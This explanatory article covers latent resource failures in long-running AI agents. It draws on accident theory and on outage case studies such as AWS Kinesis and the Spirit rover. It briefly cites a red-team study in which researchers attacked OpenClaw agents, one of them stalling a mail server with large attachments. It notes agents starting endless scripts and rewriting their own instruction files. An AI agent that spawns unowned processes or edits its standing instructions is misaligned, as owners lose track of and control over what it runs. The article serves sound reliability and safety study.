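# Latent resource failures in long-running AI agents and how to detect them

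## What long-running agents accumulate

A long-running agent is a language model with tools that keeps its state and acts over days or longer, often without a person starting each action. It might answer email or repair failing software builds overnight. As it works, it accumulates notes, transcripts, downloaded files, background programs, scheduled jobs and logins to other services. Almost none of this does harm on the day it appears. A latent resource failure occurs when some of it grows, goes stale or outlives its purpose and causes a task to fail weeks later, often in a part of the system that seems unrelated to the cause.

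Server operators have dealt with such failures for decades. One common kind, called software aging, is the gradual loss of performance or reliability in software that keeps running. Research on agents themselves is young, and many conclusions about them still rest on analogy with servers, since an agent runs on a machine whose disk, process list and clock behave as they do on any other machine.

People use the word "long-running" loosely. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* separates long-horizon reasoning, in which a model plans over many dependent steps, from long-running execution, in which a process keeps going for hours or days. The longest uninterrupted runs now last days. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the company's coding agent, Codex, worked for about 25 hours on one design tool and used about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models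 process and generate, and by which providers usually bill). Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reported that Anthropic's Claude spent 11 days, with limited human guidance, turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. Everyday runs are shorter. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), agents can work alone for minutes or hours, though users at the 99th percentile inside the company ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using several agents in parallel.

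Idle time also matters for accumulation, because files stay on the disk and passwords get older whether or not the model is doing anything. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers on its hosting platform, describes an agent as something that exists continuously but runs intermittently. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, follows an agent that orders factory parts. It waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods, with short bursts of work in between. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts a coding agent five times a day to work on eight code repositories, while Holloran reviews and merges the results.

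### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own keeps nothing between calls. Each call takes in text, up to the limit set by the model's context window, and returns text. Nearly everything else that turns a model into an agent is in the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, schedule and context.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes in detail one deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own machines. In February 2026, the team ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine with a 20 GB disk, and connected them to email and a chat server. The team gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and did not follow OpenClaw's own security recommendations. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Because the team was looking for single counterexamples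 and did not measure failure rates, the study shows some of what can happen to such agents but not how often it does.

An OpenClaw agent's standing instructions are stored in a folder of plain text files called the workspace. One file holds operating instructions, and others hold the agent's persona, its conventions for using tools and a profile of its user. On every turn (each round in which the model receives input and acts), the harness inserts these files into the context. By default, it truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so they can grow without any edits by the owner, the person who deploys the agent and controls its environment.

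The same folder contains the memory store, the files or database in which an agent keeps information between sessions. OpenClaw's version has a curated file, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts and decisions, and append-only daily logs. Under the default instructions, the agent reads today's and yesterday's logs when a session starts. Older logs remain on disk, where a search tool can find them. After 100 days of daily logging, there are 98 logs that the agent doesn't routinely read.

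Conversations also outgrow the context window, so the harness shortens the agent's history by summarizing or deleting parts of it, a process called compaction. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration* page, compaction keeps the latest 20,000 tokens word for word and replaces everything earlier with a single summary. Shortly before compaction, the harness runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping. The agent is also responsible for tidying its memory files. OpenClaw's default instruction file lists reviewing and updating MEMORY.md among the jobs an agent may do without asking. This gives little assurance that the upkeep will happen, since Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely took up work on their own and usually waited for detailed instructions.

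Two mechanisms, scheduled jobs and heartbeats, start a turn without a person. A scheduled job, often called a cron job after the Unix scheduler, runs at a set time or interval. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, the scheduler is part of the harness, not the model, and stores jobs on disk so that they survive a restart. A heartbeat is a periodic turn in which the harness prompts the agent to check for work. In the OpenClaw version that Shapira and colleagues used, heartbeats ran every 30 minutes by default. The harness pointed the agent to a checklist, and if nothing needed attention, the agent replied HEARTBEAT_OK, which the harness discarded without showing it to anyone.

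A heartbeat turn normally ends without a message to the owner, so an owner who receives nothing cannot tell whether the agent checked and found nothing or never ran. The name can mislead people who come from server operations, where a heartbeat is a signal a machine sends to show it is working, and silence raises an alarm.

OpenClaw's developers have since changed the details. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page gives NO_REPLY as the silent reply, lists HEARTBEAT_OK as a legacy form, and cautions that a turn that only started background work is "not an all-clear". In the newer configuration guide, heartbeat settings have moved into ordinary scheduled jobs, and a new installation creates the periodic check but leaves it switched off.

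### What piles up

Long-running agents accumulate stored data, among other things. Cloudflare warns developers that an agent's data "grows unbounded" over months unless they manage it, and that a three-month conversation will exhaust the context window long before the project ends.

| Resource | What makes it grow | Limit | First symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Messages, tool results and the files that the harness inserts | The context window, or the earlier point at which compaction starts | Slower, costlier turns; details from early in the work go missing |
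| Memory files | Notes that the agent adds and seldom deletes | 20,000 characters per inserted workspace file in OpenClaw's defaults; otherwise the disk | The agent acts against an instruction that its file still contains |
| Transcripts | Every session, including heartbeat turns and job runs | A retention rule or size budget, if there is one; otherwise the disk | Slow searches and slow loading of old sessions |
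| Disk | All stored text, plus downloads, software packages, logs and mail attachments | The size of the volume | A failed write, often in a program that did not fill the disk |
| Processes | Background commands and scripts with no stopping condition | Memory, processor time, the operating system's cap on processes | Sluggish replies; the system kills a program to free memory |
| Scheduled jobs | Jobs that the agent or owner adds and nobody cancels | Often no cap on their number; in practice, machine time and the model provider's rate limits | Late or overlapping runs, repeated messages |
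| Open connections | Connections that a program opens and never closes | Caps on open files and sockets, on this machine or the remote one | New connections fail while old ones still work |
| Credentials | Each new service adds a key or login, and every one of them ages | The expiry date, or the day somebody revokes it | A login error in a log that nobody reads |
| Spending | Every turn, idle ones included, and every repeat of a long context | A spending cap or account balance; without one, the owner's means | A larger bill, or a sudden refusal of all calls |

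The evidence for these rows is uneven. Shapira and colleagues observed growing memory files and disk use, agents starting endless scripts and jobs, and a failing mail login. The entries on context and transcripts are inferred from developers' product documentation. The row on open connections extrapolates from ordinary servers, where programs that fail to close connections are a common problem.

A restart clears only part of what an agent accumulates. On Cloudflare's platform, variables in working memory, running timers and unfinished web requests disappear, while databases and schedules survive. This design lets an agent recover from a crash, but it also preserves any problems in the databases and schedules.

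Spending is the row most specific to agents, because an agent costs money even when it has nothing to do. A heartbeat turn every 30 minutes makes 48 a day. If five workspace files have all reached the 20,000-character cut-off, the harness inserts 100,000 characters each turn, or about 25,000 tokens at the usual rough rate of four characters per token. The agent then takes in about 1.2 million tokens a day, plus any conversation history, even if it has nothing to report. OpenClaw has a setting that leaves the workspace files out of heartbeat turns, but it is off by default.

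Some entries in the third column are set by the hardware and others are chosen by people. A limit is the level of use at which a resource stops working, whether or not anyone chose that level. A quota is a limit that somebody set for one agent, user or service. Under OpenClaw's earlier defaults, the transcripts of stored sessions had no size budget, so the disk was the limit. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, the default budget is now 10 GB per agent. This is closer to a quota, but it is a target for cleanup and "not a guaranteed physical ceiling".

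### Latent resource failure

A latent condition is a weakness in a system that causes no visible harm until an event, called the trigger, exposes it. In a latent resource failure, the weakness is a stored or consumed resource that grows, decays or loses its owner until work fails. For example, suppose an agent tries to download a 300 MB file to a disk with 200 MB free. The error message will be about the download, but the download is only the trigger. The disk was already filling up, so a smaller file would have failed a few days later.

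A latent resource failure differs from an ordinary crash, in which a program stops because of a bad input or a bug and the cause is near the point of failure. A latent resource failure may also end in a crash, for instance when memory runs out, so the crash alone does not show what went wrong. An attack differs more in intent than in mechanism. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher stalled a mail server with about ten large attachments, but enough ordinary mail could in principle fill the same storage without anyone intending harm.

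A plain model error is a wrong answer that would be as likely in the agent's first hour as in its third month. A rough way to distinguish it from a failure caused by accumulated state is to give the failed task to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same model and original instructions but an empty memory store and a clean machine. If the copy also fails, the accumulated state is probably not the cause. If it succeeds, the accumulated state is worth checking, though a single success proves little because models vary from run to run. A model error can also become part of the accumulated state. If an agent misreads a date and writes the wrong one into MEMORY.md, every later session inherits the mistake.

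Growth to a limit is the easiest form of accumulation to picture and measure. Use of a resource rises until, at some known or unknown point, work stops. Disks, context windows, process counts and budgets all behave this way.

Stored content can decay without any resource level rising. A supplier's address may go out of date, a summary of a summary may drop the one exception that mattered, or a password may expire. The file may stay the same size and still open normally, so checks on size or availability don't detect the problem. Only comparing the file's contents with information outside the file reveals the problem.

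Agents also accumulate jobs and resources without an owner, meaning that no person or current task is responsible for them. For example, a script might watch a folder for a project that ended last month, or a scheduled job might mail a report to someone who has left. These jobs may run without errors, so to find them, somebody has to know what should be running and compare that with what is. Cloudflare advises developers to cancel every schedule explicitly before deleting an agent, which works if someone notices that the agent is no longer needed.

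One form of accumulation can cause another. A script that nobody owns may write a line to a log every second until the log fills the disk. An operator who deletes the log delays the problem by only a few weeks, because the script is still running.

### Time to a limit

For growth toward a limit there is a simple estimate of how long remains:

T = (L − u) / r

Here L is the limit, u is the current use, r is the growth per unit of time, net of any cleanup, and T is the time left. In an invented example, an agent with a disk like those in the study has 20 GB in total, uses 5 GB and adds 0.15 GB a day, so T = (20 − 5) / 0.15 = 100 days. The same calculation works for characters in a memory file or dollars in an account. A workspace file of 14,000 characters that grows by 300 a day reaches OpenClaw's default cut-off in 20 days, after which part of the file no longer reaches the model automatically.

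The formula assumes that r stays constant, which is doubtful for agents because they can add to their own workload. If every few days an agent creates another job that keeps its own log, daily growth rises. Growth that starts at 0.15 GB a day, as before, but increases by 0.003 GB every day would look the same as constant growth on day one. After t days, however, the disk would have gained 0.15t + 0.0015t² GB, which reaches the free 15 GB in about 62 days instead of 100.

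Growth also comes in jumps. In the steady case, the disk holds 9.5 GB on day 30. If the agent then downloads a 10 GB dataset, only 0.5 GB is left, and the disk fills about three days later. Cleanup can also distort the estimate. A nightly job that deletes old files can hold r near zero for months, so T looks endless until the job stops. L can change too, for example when several agents share a disk or spending cap and each tracks only its own use. An operator who recalculates T every day from the past week's growth will notice acceleration in time, but may get little or no warning of a jump. The 10 GB download leaves three days to respond, while a 12 GB download would have filled the disk immediately.

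## How accident theory explains failures that lie dormant

The idea that a failure may begin years before anyone notices it comes from the study of industrial disasters. From the 1970s on, sociologists, psychologists and engineers read the inquiry reports on mine tips, reactors and ferries, and repeatedly found that the causes were much older than the accidents. They were writing about organizations, so their findings apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for the model, which has no boss, budget or launch date. Much of what they wrote about pressure from managers, budgets and deadlines applies instead to the people who deploy the agent.

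### Incubation

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three disasters. Before each one, Turner found an incubation period in which events that conflicted with people's beliefs about a hazard accumulated without anyone noticing or understanding them. A precipitating event then exposed them all at once. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective, quotes the fuller version from Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, which has six stages: a period when everyone's precautions seem adequate, incubation, the precipitating event, the disaster itself, the rescue, and a revision of the old beliefs.

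One of the three disasters was at Aberfan, a Welsh mining village. In October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid onto the village school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The tip stood on a spring and had slipped before, and the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But the letters were about slurry, the wet fine waste, and residents thought the danger was over once they believed the Board had agreed to stop tipping it. Turner called this a decoy, a visible problem that draws attention away from a bigger one. Lagadec's *La catastrophe d'Aberfan* (2021) says people produced the disaster by ignoring its warning signs. Beliefs changed slowly even afterwards. Petley's *Aberfan* (2016) recounts that the Board denied responsibility through much of the inquiry, and that its counsel did not plainly answer whether the disaster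 could have been avoided until a closing speech on day 74.

In Turner's account, somebody usually has part of the evidence, often an outsider whose complaints the organization discounts. Other evidence gets lost because many parties each know a little, because the rules are out of date and people ignore them, or because nobody wants to think about the worst outcome. The final mistake matters relatively little because so many problems have accumulated by then.

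### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) describes how a relief valve there stuck open and the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, so the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

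Perrow blamed two properties of such systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene before the damage spreads. According to the theory, major accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties (Choo, 2008, *Organizational Disasters*). But Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from one major, preventable failure, and only "a substantial minority" from small failures that interacted unexpectedly. In that minority, better training and more alarms would not have helped much, but looser coupling might have. An agent with its own disk is loosely coupled in this sense, because a full disk stops only that agent and its owner has time to look, whereas ten agents sharing a disk would all stop together.

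### Latent conditions and Swiss cheese

The term "latent" entered accident research largely through the British psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone at the controls. A latent failure lies dormant and usually comes from a decision by designers, managers or maintenance staff. As evidence, Reason cited an industry analysis that identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events at nuclear plants. By his reckoning, operators had initiated only about 8% of those causes.

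Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote of latent conditions instead, and added that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. Giving an agent a 20 GB disk can be a sensible choice and still be the latent condition behind a failure four months later. The article also presents the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defense, such as an alarm, a procedure or an attentive person, is like a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

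Reason was optimistic about prevention because, although nobody can foresee every trigger, latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs". In the 1990 paper, he also distinguished general types of failure, such as poor training, from their tokens, the individual unsafe acts that result. Remedies should target the type, because preventing one token does not stop the type from producing others. In an agent, a script whose log fills the disk would be a token, and the lack of any rule for stopping background scripts would be the type.

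### Drift

A condition can also stay in place because people see it and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, but NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the shuttle was safe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which violating a safety norm comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. By the eve of the launch, according to Barkett and colleagues, the burden of proof had reversed, and engineers who worried about the cold had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. An agent's owner could make the same mistake by dismissing a disk warning every Monday because nothing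 broke the week before.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how work can drift toward unsafe operation without anyone misreading a warning. People have many ways to do a job and keep trying small variations. Managers push them to lower costs, and they tend to prefer less effort, so over time their practice moves toward the boundary of safe operation. Layers of defense can hide this movement, because when one layer has already failed, the others still hold and the violation has no visible effect.

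Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The causal tree includes the ship's stability, the design of the berths, excess cargo, excess passengers and the pressure of the timetable. People in separate departments made the decisions behind these conditions while trying to save time or money, and none of them could see the state of all the defenses. Rasmussen thought that if one root cause were removed in such cases, another would very likely trigger the accident later.

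Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only as long as somebody keeps up the pressure. He thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it, because "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examined how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the slow replacement of written procedure by whatever works locally. This drift does little harm while groups work separately, but when they suddenly depend on one another, each expects the others to follow written rules that none of them still follows. Erik Hollnagel describes a similar gap between "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done",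 and the paper *Barry Turner* quotes him tracing the distinction back to Turner. In some AI agents, the written procedure itself could drift, since an OpenClaw agent that has edited its own instructions may no longer be reading the ones its owner remembers writing.

### Accounts from software operations

Software engineers took up a text from medicine, Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, which consists of 18 short propositions about patient safety. The blog post *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective* (2009) recommended them to everyone who runs large websites. Cook argued that complex systems always contain several flaws, each too small to cause a failure alone, and that the mixture changes as people alter the system. The systems keep running in a degraded state because they have redundancy and operators compensate for the flaws. Reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier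 near misses, but Cook thought it naive to conclude that someone should have recognized the danger. Cook was also wary of the usual fixes, which tend to add complexity and coupling and so allow new flaws, and instead favored operators who have dealt with enough failures to sense when a system is near its limits.

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a 2017 workshop at which engineers from a consortium that included Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX compared three of their own incidents. One of them was close to a latent resource failure. A normally reliable system took far too long to start, and even simple commands on its main server took minutes. The engineers found nothing wrong with that server or the network. The trouble was in Logstash, a downstream program that collected log messages. It was accepting messages only intermittently, so a network buffer on the main server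 filled up and the server's logging stalled. An audit tool on the server had to write every command an operator typed to the same log, so each command hung until the write timed out, including the commands that engineers typed to find the fault. Stopping Logstash solved the problem.

A workshop participant called this kind of weakness dark debt, after dark matter. Technical debt, the older term, refers to shortcuts in code that developers know about and can clean up later. Dark debt lies in interactions between distant parts of a system, and nobody can recognize it until an anomaly reveals it. SNAFUcatchers concluded that no specific countermeasure exists, and hoped that skilled responders and better postmortems would help. When critics said that design reviews and testing would prevent such failures, the group replied that the companies in question already used both. The usual precautions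 are therefore not enough, but a more specific test might still find such a weakness. In the Logstash case, an engineer might have discovered the hanging commands by deliberately slowing the log collector.

An invented case illustrates the differences. An agent starts a script for a project and never stops it. The script's log grows for four months and fills the disk, and the owner's nightly backup fails.

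| Theory | Who could have seen it coming | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation (Turner) | An outsider, such as a colleague who complained that backups were slow | Treating the complaint as evidence against the belief that all was well |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Perhaps nobody, if the script and the backup interacted in an unplanned way | A separate disk for backups |
| Latent conditions (Reason) | Anyone who audited the setup | A rule that every background script has a stopping time |
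| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | The owner, who saw the warnings and grew used to them | A reviewer who does not share the owner's deadlines |
| Drift to the boundary (Rasmussen) | No single person, if several people's jobs used the disk | Showing all of them how much space remains |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Someone who compared the written setup with what was running | Making that comparison before other work depends on the agent |
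| Degraded systems (Cook) | An operator who had lived through full disks before | Practice with failures |
| Dark debt (SNAFUcatchers) | Nobody, until the backup failed | Fast diagnosis, and a postmortem that others read |

### Objections and evidence

The sharpest conflict in the table is between Reason, who thought that people can find latent conditions in advance, and the SNAFUcatchers, who thought that people cannot find dark debt in advance. For resource failures, each is right about part of the problem. An owner can check free disk space or a password's expiry date on any day, and so estimate when a limit will arrive. But the owner may not learn which program will fail first when the disk fills, or what depends on that program, until the failure happens.

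The most serious objection to all of these theories is hindsight bias. Once people know the outcome, they can easily pick out the facts that led to it and call them latent. Cook considered this bias the main obstacle to accident investigation, and Turner also warned against judging decision-makers by what became clear only later. Perrow pointed to a related sampling problem. Investigators study the systems that failed and leave out systems with the same features that did not fail. For example, finding cluttered memory files in nine out of ten failed agents does not help explain the failures if nine out of ten healthy agents have them too.

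In the 1990 paper, Reason admitted that the theory's terms were "still unacceptably vague". The theory would succeed, Reason wrote, only if researchers found general indicators of a system's health and showed that these correlated with accident rates across many systems. It would be worthless if they could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. Reason cited one comparison of this kind, a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén of safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. An effective safety information system was the second-best feature for distinguishing the two groups, after top managers' concern with safety. This is decent evidence that feedback matters, though nearly every theory in the table would have predicted it.

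In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason was more cautious about how far back to look, writing that the emphasis on causes remote in time and place from the accident might have gone too far. Remote causes such as a company's culture or a country's economy are also present in many organizations that never have the accident, so they explain little about the one that did. The people running the system can also rarely change them.

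Another group of critics argued that the Swiss cheese model is too linear. Hollnagel classed it with models that trace harm along a path from an underlying weakness to a loss, and argued that ordinary variations in several people's work can combine into an accident with no such path. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen when every component works as designed. For example, a reporting job might fail because it needs a 45-day-old transcript, while a cleanup job deletes all transcripts after 30 days, even though both programs work as designed. In *Drift into Failure*, Sidney Dekker argues against hunting for broken components. He stresses that each step of a drift makes sense to the person taking it.

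Defenders of Reason's model can answer that critics often attack the Swiss cheese drawing rather than the theory. In the theory, the holes move constantly, and the 1990 paper describes several causes acting together, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, shows that it developed in steps over about ten years, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall. The drawing leaves most of this out, but it is the part that most people remember, and someone who uses it to look for missing barriers will not find the kind of failure Leveson describes.

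The theories are also hard to refute. If every complex system contains latent flaws and catastrophe is "always just around the corner", as Cook put it, then an accident confirms the theory, but a year without one does not count against it. Perrow specified which systems should have accidents, which makes his version look more testable, but Turner and Nick Pidgeon, in the second edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, found complexity and coupling difficult to use in practice and probably not independent of each other. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer simulation of Rasmussen's drift reproduces the behavior he described. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, because building in the pressures does produce the drift, but it is not evidence that any real organization drifts that way.

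Dekker has observed that latent failures, normalization of deviance and practical drift all refer to disaster incubation in one way or another. If so, the theories may be more useful as a list of places to look than as rival explanations. The list is still useful for agents because a forgotten script or an expired key is far more concrete than a safety culture, and an owner can check for it while the machine is still working normally.

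### Accident theory applied to AI

Barkett and colleagues offer the fullest application to AI so far, though they study the companies that build models rather than the agents those companies sell. They compare *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and argue that the same four mechanisms now operate at AI laboratories: pressure to ship, false comfort from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act, and weak independent oversight. They acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun", because the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster, and that the facts they cite also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose checking what prompts companies to revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information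 if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting.

Research on agents mostly doesn't use the vocabulary of accident theory, but some of it describes the same pattern. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in an agent system in everyday use. No task visibly failed, no detector raised an alarm, and people discovered the problems hours to months later. This is direct evidence that failures incubate in agents, but it can't show how often, because the study selected incidents that had gone unnoticed. Because no task visibly failed, earlier research would have missed these problems. For example, a widely used catalog of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail came from more than 1,600 records of benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong answer or an unfinished task.

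*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, reports that failures often become visible somewhere other than where they began, and that most methods for tracing a failure assume a single cause with a single effect. If Reason and Cook are right, such methods will often identify only the trigger. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to divide responsibility when several agents cause harm, provides a small test of the claim about joint causes. It drew on 42 public records of accidents with robots, mostly in workplaces. In every incident that involved more than one failure, the failures had to occur together to cause the harm. That fits the theory, but the evidence comes from physical robots, and the records have the bias Perrow described, because they leave out robots that had two faults but hurt no one.

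### Five questions for an incident

The theories suggest five questions to ask about any incident, and the objections to those theories help investigators judge how strictly to answer them. The questions apply to agent failures and ordinary software postmortems, whether the outage came from an unmonitored limit or a quota that someone set.

1. When did the condition enter? The answer should be a date or a change, such as the day somebody created a job without an end. If nobody can say when a condition began, or if healthy systems have it as well, "latent" may only be a label from hindsight.

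2. What margin hid it? Free space, automatic retries, a spare server or a person who tidied up by hand can all keep a weakness from showing. The size of the margin and the speed at which it shrank determine how long the condition could lie dormant.

3. What signal existed? Only something from before the failure counts, such as a log entry, a complaint or a number that was rising at the time. A measurement that nobody was taking is a gap in the monitoring, not a missed warning.

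4. Who could have seen it? This means a particular person or program with access to the signal and a reason to look at it. Sometimes the honest answer is nobody, as Perrow and the SNAFUcatchers would expect, and then faster recovery is a better investment than another alarm.

5. What was the trigger? It helps to ask as well whether a different event would have done the same damage a week later. If so, preventing that one trigger would leave the condition in place.

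## Resources that grow toward an unwatched limit

An owner can estimate when steady growth will reach a limit only by measuring that growth. Some engineering teams have failed to do this despite having far more staff than most agent owners. Many limits have no effect until something reaches them. A disk that is 95% full stores a small file as well as an empty disk does. When the operating system refuses a request, the program that made it may have used almost none of the resource, like the download in the earlier example. If the program's developers never planned for a refusal, the program may wait forever, retry in a loop or continue with incomplete data. People often notice the problem first in another program that depends on it.

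### Software aging

The state that a running program builds up can make it more likely to fail, even though its code does not change. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping a program while it still works and restarting it from a clean state. They described using the method at AT&T on a system that collected telephone billing data. A planned restart causes some downtime, so it is worthwhile only if the program's risk of failure rises the longer it runs.

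Several kinds of accumulation can raise that risk. In a memory leak, a program allocates memory and never frees it. A program can also fail to release handles, its references to open files, locks and network connections, until it reaches the operating system's limit. Fragmentation leaves plenty of free space but in small, scattered pieces, so a request for one large block fails. Numerical error accumulates when a program repeats a calculation that involves rounding. For example, a clock that adds a tenth of a second at each step drifts slightly further each time because binary arithmetic can only approximate one tenth. Monitoring total memory use would reveal the leak but not the clock's drift, and it could miss fragmentation too.

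In the 1990s, most evidence for software aging was anecdotal. Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998), in *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, therefore took readings every 15 minutes for about 53 days from Unix workstations in a university department. Four machines had 12 outages between them. On three of the four, the last readings before an outage pointed to exhausted resources, mainly memory or swap space (disk space used when memory runs short). The team left out failures with no sign of exhaustion, so the count doesn't measure what share of all failures aging causes. The fourth machine, a public workstation, failed four times, each time within six hours after the department's file server failed, so the cause was probably not on the workstation itself.

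In *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, Grottke, Li and colleagues (2006) tried to speed up software aging by slightly overloading a web server with requests for 25 days. Its response time rose by 0.061 milliseconds an hour, or about 37 milliseconds over the test, and a statistical test confirmed the trend. Free physical memory rose slightly, so an operator who checked only that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Swap use climbed through each week and then dropped at about 4 a.m. on Sunday. The team traced the drop to a scheduled job that archived the server's logs and, as a side effect, restarted its worker processes. An administrator who moved the logs elsewhere and deleted the job could have removed the only thing limiting swap use.

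### The Kinesis outage

On November 25, 2020, a small addition of servers disrupted several Amazon Web Services (AWS) products in Northern Virginia for most of a day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020). Kinesis carries streams of data, such as log records, between programs. Its front-end servers check each request and pass it to the right group of back-end servers, using a map that each keeps in memory. To keep their maps current, the front-end servers exchanged messages, and each ran a separate operating system thread (a line of execution within a program) for every other front-end server.

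With n front-end servers, each server needs n − 1 of these threads, and the whole fleet needs n(n − 1), or roughly n². AWS said only that the fleet had "many thousands" of servers and did not publish the thread limit. In a hypothetical fleet of 5,000, adding 50 servers raises the count on each server from 4,999 to 5,049 and the fleet's total from about 25.0 million to 25.5 million. The limit applied to each server separately, but every server had about the same number of threads, so they all reached the limit at about the same time and none could take over for the others.

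Engineers began adding the servers at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time and finished at 3:47. Existing servers took up to an hour to detect the new ones and start threads for them. The first alarms came at 5:15, about an hour and a half after the engineers finished. Servers that had passed the thread limit could not finish building their maps, and without a usable map they could not route requests. The engineers saw errors in every part of the servers' calls, which made it hard to tell the cause from its side effects. They suspected the new servers and began removing them as a precaution, but kept investigating because some errors seemed unrelated to the addition.

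By 7:51 the engineers had a couple of candidate causes, and every likely fix required restarting the entire front-end fleet. The leading candidate, a problem that seemed to be using up memory, was wrong. Acting on it would have doubled the recovery time, because the servers would have needed a second fix and restart. At 9:39 the engineers confirmed that the real cause was the thread limit. They did not raise it, because they had not tested a higher value and removing the new servers had already brought the thread count back below the limit. The first restarted servers took traffic at 10:07. Rebuilding the maps competed with answering requests, so the engineers could bring back only a few hundred servers an hour. Kinesis returned to normal at 10:23 p.m., nearly 13 hours after they had confirmed the cause.

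Meanwhile the failure had spread to other services, partly through buffers meant to absorb short interruptions. Cognito, which handles logins for customers' applications, sent its usage records to Kinesis and kept unsent records in a local buffer. It did not need Kinesis to log anyone in. But the interruption lasted for hours, and a latent bug made Cognito's web servers wait on the backlogged buffers, so logins failed. The Cognito team added servers to hold more records, which helped until about 7 a.m. The team then changed the software to depend less on Kinesis, and Cognito was working normally by 2:18 p.m. AWS also had trouble telling customers about the outage at first, because the usual tool for updating its public status page depended on Cognito.

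Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, sent measurements from every run to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which relied on Kinesis. At 6:15 a.m., customers' functions began to fail because unsent measurements were taking up too much memory on Lambda's machines. Engineers relieved the shortage at 10:36. The thread limit in Kinesis had caused failed logins in one service and a memory shortage in another.

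Afterwards AWS moved to fewer, larger servers, so each needed fewer threads, and added detailed alarms for thread use. It also planned to test a higher thread limit. AWS sped up a project, already under way, to divide the front-end fleet into cells, separate groups that each stay within a tested size. If each server in a cell of fixed size m keeps threads only for the other servers in that cell, it needs m − 1 threads, however many cells AWS adds.

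### The Spirit rover

NASA's Mars rover Spirit had a similar failure in 2004. It landed on January 4 and stopped communicating normally on January 21. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (Reeves and Neilson, 2005), an account by two Jet Propulsion Laboratory engineers, traces the cause to a commercial file-system program. Spirit stored its data as files in 224 MB of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. At every start-up, the program built a description of those files in working memory. Deleting a file freed its space in flash, but its entry still took up working memory. A directory that had once held 1,000 files and now held 10 still needed enough working memory to describe 1,000.

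Spirit's stored files reached a limit in working memory, where a little over 4 MB was normally free for the whole system. The developers had believed that the capacity of the flash was the only limit. Two wrong settings then made the shortage much worse. One let the file-system program keep taking memory without any maximum, when it should have had a fixed share. When no memory remained, the other made the computer suspend the task that had asked for it instead of refusing the request and letting the task continue.

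Spirit had accumulated files during its flight to Mars, and on January 21 a test of a mirror motor created many more. A task stopped when its request for memory failed. A health check detected this and restarted the computer, as designed. But at start-up the program rebuilt its description of the files and used up the memory again, causing another restart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* (2004), the computer rebooted more than 130 times.

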